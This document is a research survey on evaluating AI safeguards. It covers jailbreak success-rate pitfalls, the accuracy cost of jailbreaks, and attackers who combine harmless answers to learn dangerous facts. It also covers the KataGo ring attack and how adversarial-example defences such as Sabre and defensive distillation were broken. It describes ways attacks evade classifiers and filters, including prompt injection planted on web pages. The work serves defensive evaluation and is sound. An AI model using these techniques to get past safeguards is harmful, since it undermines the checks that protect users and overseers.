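Most published success rates are the share of requests on which an attack worked, but some use other units. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, reports the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that papers often compare rates based on different numbers of attempts, which they liken to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. In one case, researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival, but they gave their method 392 attempts at each request and counted only one final answer from the rival. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time would succeed on about 98% of requests.

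The number of answers an attack is allowed to produce can change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues found that one method beat another by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but lost by 16% to 66% when each could produce at most five answers. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

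A fair comparison should also repeat the plain request as often as the jailbreak. An earlier study gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts, and the best reached 88% success on a version of Llama 2. It tried the plain requests only once, with 31% success. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times, with the model set to give more varied answers, and got 83%. They used a slightly different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the number of attempts.

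Some of the requests in that study weren't really harmful, either. One was a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, and answering it would hardly be a safeguard failure. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two.

A single example can still prove that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt attacks that serve only as an "existence proof", and an expert can check one answer by hand. Problems arise when someone uses a success rate to claim how weak a safeguard is, or that one safeguard is weaker than another.

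How much a 1% success rate matters depends on the threat model. An attacker needs to make 500 attempts before the company closes the account, and then recognise the five or so answers that worked. That is easy if the other 495 are refusals, but harder if they are plausible instructions that contain mistakes. Someone who hides a prompt injection on a popular web page has neither problem, because every AI agent that reads the page is another attempt and the attacker doesn't need to pick out the successes.

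### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbroken model may agree to help but give wrong answers. This is difficult to test on dangerous requests because evaluators would need the right answers and an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained some models to refuse biology or mathematics. For another model, they reworded sums so that its existing safeguards would block them, for example by asking for the total of one bomb and one bomb. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

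The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The jailbroken model's accuracy covers only the questions it answered, so refusals don't affect it. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right but gets 45% right when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%, because its accuracy fell by half.

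Some jailbreaks barely reduced a model's accuracy, while one reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. On the reworded maths problems, some attacks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy, so a jailbreak's success rate was little guide to the quality of the answers.

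They also found that larger models lost about as much performance as smaller ones. That did not hold when Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on newer Claude models using five sets of biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its maximum amount of reasoning. With the strongest jailbreak, the automated one mentioned earlier, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, that jailbreak got past Anthropic's classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model.

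More capable models seem to cope better with the codes and convoluted instructions that many jailbreaks use. Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past the company's current classifiers. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and it fell by an average of 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model acted as an agent. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe. The empty jailbreaks of 2024 are a good reason to check an attack's answers, but they don't justify assuming that a new attack on a strong model will also be empty.

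### Harm without a forbidden answer

Bad judges and generous counting usually make attacks look stronger than they are. But a test that only checks for forbidden answers can make an attack look weaker than it is, because someone may learn something dangerous from several answers that are each harmless.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls someone who does this an inferential adversary and measures success by how much the attacker learns. If the attacker gave the correct answer a probability of p beforehand and q afterwards, the leak is q × log(q/p). Weighting by q makes a gain count for more if it leaves the attacker confident in the correct answer. Going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the first counts a hundred times as much.

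The test used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had classed as dangerous. A smaller model, acting as the attacker, used a larger, protected model to find the answers. It gained more information from permitted answers than from a standard jailbreak, and it set off the filters less often. An evaluator who checked each answer for forbidden content would have recorded no success.

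This makes a perfect refusal record weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a chatbot could refuse every forbidden request and still leak dangerous knowledge to people who would misuse it. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that strictly limits such leaks must limit what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the dangerous ones.

The experiment may overstate the danger. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that strong models answer questions from this collection when asked directly, and that the indirect route makes their answers less accurate. If so, the questions are a poor stand-in for knowledge that a safeguard protects. This objection concerns the choice of questions, though, and a better set would still need a test of what the attacker learned from all the answers together.

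## A flaw in the build or a flaw in the design

After an attack has genuinely succeeded, the designer must decide whether to repair the safeguard or abandon it. Böhme's cycle of attack and repair suggests a test. The designer fixes the flaw that the attack exploited, and the same attackers try again with the same method, access and budget. If they fail, they spend more until they succeed or run out of money. The designer's decision should depend on whether the new attack works in the same way as the old one and how much more it costs.

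| Result of the new attack | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No break, even with a larger budget | The flaw was in the build, as far as attackers with that budget can tell |
| A different kind of break, at much higher cost | The old flaw was in the build, though the safeguard has another |
| A different kind of break, at about the same cost | The safeguard has several weak points, from a careless build or a poor design |
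| The same kind of break, at much higher cost | The repair helped but did not reach the cause |
| The same kind of break, at about the same cost | The flaw is in the design, or the repair was a bad one |

Suppose a jailbreak filter reads only the first 5,000 words of a request, and attackers discover in two days that they can put the harmful part at the end. The engineers then make the filter read the whole request. If the attackers now need two months and succeed with an unrelated trick, the word limit was a bug. If they need only another two days and succeed by spreading the harmful part throughout a long request, both attacks probably exploit the filter's inability to follow long texts, which the engineers have not fixed.

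Rerunning the old attack is only the first half of testing a repaired system. For example, Anthropic's figure for its new Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique that prompted the repair.

### An error that made a defence look strong

Sabre is a defence against adversarial examples, accepted by a leading security conference in 2024. It cleans a picture before passing it to a classifier. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard set of small colour pictures from 29% to 11%.

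Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to an error in the designers' test. Their code replaced the gradient of the cleaning step with a crude estimate, a technique meant for steps that have no usable gradient. Sabre's cleaning step had a usable gradient, so the estimate was unnecessary and sent the attack in poor directions. Carlini corrected one line, and Sabre's accuracy on attacked colour pictures fell to 0%.

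Fixing a bug normally makes a safeguard stronger, but fixing this one removed Sabre's apparent robustness because the bug was in the measurement. The published results contained signs of it. Sabre appeared to classify about 93% of pictures correctly even when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. On recordings of spoken commands, it was right 84% of the time without an attack and up to 96% of the time under one. The designers replied that cleaning removes noise from all inputs, and that the existence of a damaging change "does not guarantee that any attack method would find" it. A particular attack may fail to find that change, but a better search can still succeed.

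The designers then revised Sabre three times, and Carlini broke each version with a change to a single line:

- The second version rounded the pixel values, using a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. On handwritten digits, with every pixel rounded to black or white, Carlini's attack succeeded 21% of the time. Other researchers had reported 13% in 2017 for rounding alone, so Sabre's own cleaning step seemed to add nothing. With finer rounding, the attack always succeeded.
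- The third version rounded at a different stage, which made the gradient zero, and appeared to get 90% of attacked colour pictures right. Carlini reduced that to 0% on the day the designers finished releasing it.
- The fourth version had no rounding. The standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

By the table's categories, this is the same kind of break, and it took about as little effort. Each version misled the attack's search, and none stayed robust once the search worked properly. The test was imperfect, however, because the designers changed many things at once and gave inconsistent accounts of what Sabre was. They first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the original defence, and later that the version without it matched the original experiments. Designers need to say before the test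 which parts are essential, because if they can redefine the design after each break, they can blame every failure on the build.

### Defensive distillation

A flaw can also be traced to the design by working out why earlier attacks failed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that developers could apply to almost any neural network classifier. Such a network computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

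p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature. These probabilities contain more information than plain labels, for example that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1. The developer then runs the second network at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped this network would react less sharply to small changes in the picture. In their tests, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour pictures. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported the method also stopped a second existing attack.

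That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to the first attack and succeeded on 96.4% of digits against a distilled network. The modified attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones.

They also explained why the original attack had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. With two labels and scores of 5 and 3, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and a small change to the picture shifts them noticeably. With scores of 500 and 300, the second probability is about 10^−87, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, which stalls the attack just as rounding pixel values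 does. But multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which one is highest, so the adversarial examples are no further from the original picture.

This points to the design because anyone who follows the instructions correctly will get the inflated scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, added two tests of the explanation. First, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack became much less successful as the temperature rose, but with a stronger attack, the size of the change needed to fool the network was unrelated to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature hindered the old attack without reducing the underlying weakness. Second, they made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, without using the distilled one, and found that strong enough examples fooled the distilled network nearly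 every time.

Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack succeeded on every picture. Distillation raised the average change needed, measured in the L2 norm, from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on colour pictures, but they judged that this provided almost no benefit. Their diagnosis was incomplete, because they could not explain why one simple attack still failed after they had corrected for the inflated scores. Later results do fit the diagnosis. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also get past distillation. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that distillation barely helps text classifiers against an attack that uses the gradient only to rank words by importance, so the gradient's size hardly matters.

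The designers accepted that the method had hidden the gradient. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the network to put unfamiliar pictures in an extra "outlier" class. In a preliminary evaluation on digits, the variant resisted many small changes and did about equally well whether or not the attacker could see inside the network, which suggests that it relied less on hiding the gradient. But it no longer uses the high temperature that produced the original results, so it is closer to a new design than to a repair, and we would learn very little about high-temperature distillation from whether its outlier class works.

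### Go programs and the ring attack

Go is a good setting for the repair test because the rules are fixed, every game has a winner, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could query on any position without seeing the internals. The second program learned to win by exploiting KataGo's mistakes, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

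Wang and colleagues' first attack took 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then added a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing cannot change the result. With this rule, the attack lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

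When the researchers repeated the method, they found a completely different attack after 2,223 GPU-days. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. The attack won 95.7% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. That the second attack was different in kind and took about 109 times as much compute is good evidence that the passing fault was a bug. The ratio overstates the increase, because the second attacker was also trained to beat KataGo when it looked ahead, and the first was not.

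The flaw behind the ring attack was much harder to repair. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, but after 1,155 more GPU-days of training, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences and attacked each again: extending the developers' training on known attacks, alternately training the attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds, and using a network with a different architecture. Most of the new attackers were trained from an earlier one, so the last column counts only the additional training.

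| Program attacked | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Further training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 (from scratch) |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| The same network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
| Also trained on the two attacks above, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
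| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 |
| The same network | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 1,237 |
| Different architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 409 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The other attacks in the table all use rings of different shapes. A human sees these as a single trick, and an amateur can defend against it almost every time by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring first. The networks seem to learn each variation separately. By Böhme's standard, the developers had fixed the reported examples but not the general attack.

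The ring attack also works on Go programs by other teams, who are unlikely to have all made the same coding mistake. Wang and colleagues' attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on their team learned the attack from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by somebody else.

Evidence that the flaw is in the design does not show which part of the design causes it. One possible cause was the convolutional network that these programs share, which builds up its view of the board from small patches and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program learns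 by playing against itself and may never face an opponent that builds such rings.

The architecture may still make some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutions with transformer layers and reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They tested this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the figure shows resistance to the known attack, not to one trained against the new network.

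### When patches keep failing

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training would remove, or so many flaws that an attacker would always find another. In a discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a commenter compared the second possibility to squeezing a balloon, because each patch would only move the weakness somewhere else. A long series of patches and new attacks is consistent with both possibilities, because in each case a patch stops the last attack and somebody then finds a new one.

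Recording how much compute each new attack takes could help distinguish a flaw in the build from a flaw in the design. Suppose attackers have to win half their games against KataGo when it searches 4,096 positions per move. If that takes them 300, 320, 290 and 310 GPU-days after four successive patches, the patches are probably just moving the weakness. If it takes 300, 900, 2,700 and 8,100, the patches are closing it off, and attacks may eventually require too much compute to attempt. The record should also include the effort that goes into the patches, since tripling the attacker's effort is of little use if the defender's rises tenfold.

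The effort measured in a test is only an upper limit on what a break requires, because there may be an easier attack that nobody tried. One easy break is therefore enough to show that a patch is weak, but a hard one may only mean that the attackers searched badly. Attackers also have to adjust their method to each patch. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares 432 settings of one attack on six defences for AI agents, and finds that the best settings for one defence were rarely the best for another. If attackers kept their old settings after a patch, breaking the system would seem to take more effort even if the system were no stronger.

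The existing records for KataGo don't meet these conditions. After the developers' three rounds of training, the successful ring attacks took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 further GPU-days, and their win rates rose from 47% to 65% to 75%. These figures look like the balloon, but the second and third attackers started from one that already beat a patched network. Tseng and colleagues also think the second was slow because of how they trained it and an unlucky choice of ring, rather than because its target was harder to beat.

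Their nine rounds of attack and defence seem to support the opposite conclusion. In the first round, the attacker needed 238 GPU-days of training to reach opponents that examined 1,024 positions per move. In the ninth, it needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach opponents that examined 512, though it had to win more of its games before moving up. In the rounds between, Tseng and colleagues stopped several attackers early, against much weaker opponents, to save computing time. A separately trained attacker also learned to beat the final network at 256 positions per move sooner than the original ring attacker had learned to beat the unpatched KataGo, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096. The defence seems to have made KataGo harder to beat when it examines many positions per move, but not when it examines fewer.

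Over the nine rounds, the defender used 282 GPU-days on the patches, while the attackers used 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, if researchers can find ways to generate the attacks with less compute.

### Systems that change without notice

Comparing how hard an attack is before and after a patch requires access to both versions. KataGo's networks are individually named and remain available for download, so Tseng and colleagues could run the same attack on a long series of them and see its win rate drop after the developers added examples of it to the training. Because Sabre's code was public, Carlini could show that the fourth version could not have produced the published results.

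Outsiders can't make such comparisons with a chatbot that its company updates without notice. Suppose a team takes three days to find a jailbreak in March and three weeks to find another in June. The company may have retrained the model, added a classifier, blocked the wording used in March or started watching the team's accounts. Or it may have changed nothing, and the team may have had worse ideas in June. To find out, the team would have to try the June attack on the March system, which is no longer available. If a second team tries the June attack in July and fails, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the company has fixed the flaw.

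The company can make these comparisons itself if it keeps its old versions. Outsiders could check its conclusion only if the company gave them access to dated versions of the whole system. A fixed version of the model alone would not be enough, because the filters around it could still change.

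## From one broken defence to its class: the record in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have models that stay the same, code that anyone can run and an agreed definition of success, all of which outsiders lack when they study a chatbot. They have therefore been able to attack many defences under similar rules and compare why they failed. In three surveys between 2017 and 2020, researchers examined 32 defences and defeated 30 of them at least partly. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are both exceptions to the claim that every defence fails, and the surveys support narrower conclusions.

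### A problem with fixed rules

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck or an airplane. The usual rule lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

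maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δ_i| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i.

Here x is the original picture, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the correct label is "truck" and the network gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11. If the attacker pushes the probability down to 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

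A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so researchers measure the share that it still labels correctly under particular attacks. That figure can be too high but not too low. Suppose that some allowed change would fool the classifier on 900 of 1,000 pictures. Its true robust accuracy is 10%, but if the attacks find such a change for only 300 of those 900, the measured figure will be 70%.

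A designer can therefore raise the reported figure by removing harmful changes or by making them harder to find. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction and notes that it is hard to tell which a defence has done.

### Ten detectors built on one belief

By 2017, several attempts to make networks label altered pictures correctly, including defensive distillation, had failed, and designers had begun trying to detect and reject such pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Some methods trained a second network to recognise altered pictures. Others ran statistical tests on the pixels or the classifier's internal values, or checked whether the label changed after blurring the picture or adding randomness to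 the network. All ten relied on adversarial examples differing from natural pictures in some way that a detector could measure.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much a white-box attacker had to change a picture to fool both the classifier and the detector. Of the ten detectors they tested, five didn't increase the change needed, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the average change, measured by the L2 norm, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

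One detector relied on a quirk of the test pictures. It looked for unusual patterns in a picture's least important components, and it found them in attacked pictures of handwritten digits. The digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels of an unaltered picture are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly brighter. On CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame, attacked and unaltered pictures no longer differed in this way.

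The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It classified each picture many times and rejected it if the answers varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the pictures altered by the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. After working out why, they designed a second attack that had to fool many randomised versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector withstood it. The detector did make attacks harder, since the size of the change needed to fool it rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on digits and about fivefold on the colour pictures in CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see the change in the colour pictures. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence "not completely broken" and considered randomisation the most promising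 direction for research.

These results refute the belief that the properties measured by the ten detectors are inherent in adversarial examples. They do not rule out an inherent property, and Carlini and Wagner mostly claimed only that none was known so far. After one of the most powerful statistical tests failed to tell sets of natural and altered pictures apart, they went further and argued that such tests would not work without significant modification. Judging a class by its strongest member is sensible, but they used a standard approximation of the test because the full version takes too long to compute, and the approximation may have caused the failure. Another statistical method in the same survey did detect altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it.

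### A shared cause

The 2018 survey, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, came closer to judging a whole class of defences because it found one reason why most of those it covered had seemed to work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine defences presented at one leading conference as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

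A defence obfuscates the gradient when it hides the direction that an attacker would follow to a harmful input but leaves the harmful input where it was. Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which this happens:

- **Shattered gradients.** A step such as rounding makes the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer.
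- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices each time it runs, so a gradient calculated for one set of choices is a poor guide to the next. One defence randomly resized the picture and added a border.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the picture through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. One defence used a long computation to "purify" the picture before the classifier saw it.

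An attacker can get round each of these by finding a better estimate of the direction. For a shattered gradient, the smooth approximation described earlier often works. For a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to reduce the thermometer defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0%, and the purifying defence's from 46% to 9%. An attack over many random choices also reduced the resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, though its designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

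The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN replaces a picture of a digit with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would let through unchanged. But the real version searches for the nearest picture imperfectly and often disrupts the attacker's changes. The team's best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The design was unsound, but faults in the implementation made it harder to break, so improving the search might have weakened the defence.

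The diagnosis supports the conclusion that even an untested defence can be broken if it only hides the gradient, because harmful inputs remain and an attacker with another way to search can find them. The two defences that did not hide the gradient also support the diagnosis. Both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed, though one of them had claimed only about 15% accuracy for changes half the usual size.

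A later defence deliberately made the gradient useless. It kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could abruptly switch which signals survived. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they added adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose to attack it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* because its success would contradict the accepted view that hiding the gradient is a fundamental flaw. They estimated the gradient's general direction from 20,000 slightly different versions of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

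### Thirteen defences with different weaknesses

That was one of thirteen defences in the 2020 survey. Tramèr and colleagues chose them from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They reported results for every defence they had initially selected, whatever the outcome. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, which few had done in 2017, but all thirteen defences still did worse than their designers had reported.

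The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for attacks within the usual limit of 8 steps per pixel value.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing the picture | 35% | 15% |
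| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Blending the picture with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, one for each label | 55% | 37% |

The weaknesses had less in common than those found in 2018. The error-correcting defence took logarithms in an order that produced large rounding errors, which made the gradient unreliable. Another defence, which used a group of networks, seemed robust mainly because its designers had stopped their attacks after ten steps. They reported 48% accuracy against changes about a third of the usual size. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and repeated attempts to 7%. A different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

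The detectors in the last row of the table failed for another reason. Their designers had tested them with an attack that raised the score of whichever wrong label was highest. Such an attack can raise every label's score equally, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label in turn. They had expected the detectors to hold because the designers seemed to have done everything right.

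Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, but they stress that no single attack strategy would have worked on all of them. They also point out that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it.

All thirteen defences had been inadequately tested, which shows a problem with how designers evaluate defences, not with the ideas behind them. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly decline to say that the techniques have no merit, and one of their results suggests that some do. When they removed one defence's pixel-deleting step and attacked only the network behind it, they could not get the network's accuracy below 10%, although it had never been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made it slightly more robust.

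The thirteen failures could also be partly luck. Even if a fifth of all defences were sound, a random sample of thirteen would include no sound ones about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055), and these thirteen were not chosen at random.

### Adversarial training

Carlini and Wagner remarked in 2017 that no defence had yet been able to classify adversarial examples correctly. In the same year, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented a form of adversarial training that could do so for many pictures. They treated defence as a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

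min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, finding the allowed change to each picture that causes the largest loss. E is the average of that worst-case loss over pictures and their labels. The outer part is the trainer's problem, finding the network parameters that minimize this average. In practice, a program alternates between the two problems, because each adjustment to the network changes its weaknesses.

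If the worst-case loss came close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But a search can show this only if it finds the worst changes. To check whether theirs did, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The changes it found differed widely but caused nearly the same loss, and no run found a much worse one. This is good evidence that the search was not missing much, though it can't rule out a rare, more harmful change.

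On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but such networks get almost none right under a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the method a year later and measured 47% accuracy, so the original claim held.

Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training is strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a fast attack that takes a single large step learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones. The same problem explains two results from the later surveys. Adding the thermometer encoding to adversarial training gave 30% accuracy, and adding pixel deletion gave 32%, both worse than adversarial training alone. Each addition had weakened the attack used in training, so the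 network trained on easier examples. A test with an equally weak attack would have shown an improvement.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training has survived strong attacks, but that does not exclude a better one. Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of a picture described earlier, comes with a proof. For any underlying classifier, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change smaller than R in the L2 norm can alter the winning label, where

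R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The winning label's share of the votes is p_A, and the runner-up's is p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% gives 0, 90% gives about 1.28 and 10% gives about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "truck" and 10% get "airplane". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 16 steps each, a total change of about 0.63, and the answer would still be "truck".

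The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. With two labels, even that classifier keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where d is the size of the change and Φ converts a position back into a share. In the example, a change of 0.4 could reduce the vote for "truck" from 90% to about 68%, but no further. At 0.64 it could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. They also prove that nobody can extend the guarantee from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

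In practice, a program estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The tester can make that chance as small as they like by taking more samples.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures with 1,000 labels. One smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 49% under any change smaller than 0.5. For changes up to 3.0, the best classifier was right on 44% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 12%. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

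These bounds can be much tighter than the usual rule for CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values in a small colour picture by 8 steps each is a change of 1.74 in the L2 norm, and at the noise level in the example, the certificate would cover that only if more than 99.97% of the noisy copies agreed. An attacker can also exceed the bound. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that makes larger changes which people still don't notice, and gets the system to issue a certificate for the wrong label. The attack doesn't disprove the theorem, but it shows that users can't tell from a certificate whether a picture is genuine.

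### How much robustness there is

"All defences fail" is true only in the sense that every known defence still gets some altered pictures wrong. Defences also get many right, and they have improved since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, with robust accuracy from 43.21% to 70.69% under the usual limit on alterations. The best of these dates from 2023. The tests have changed since 2017, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is large.

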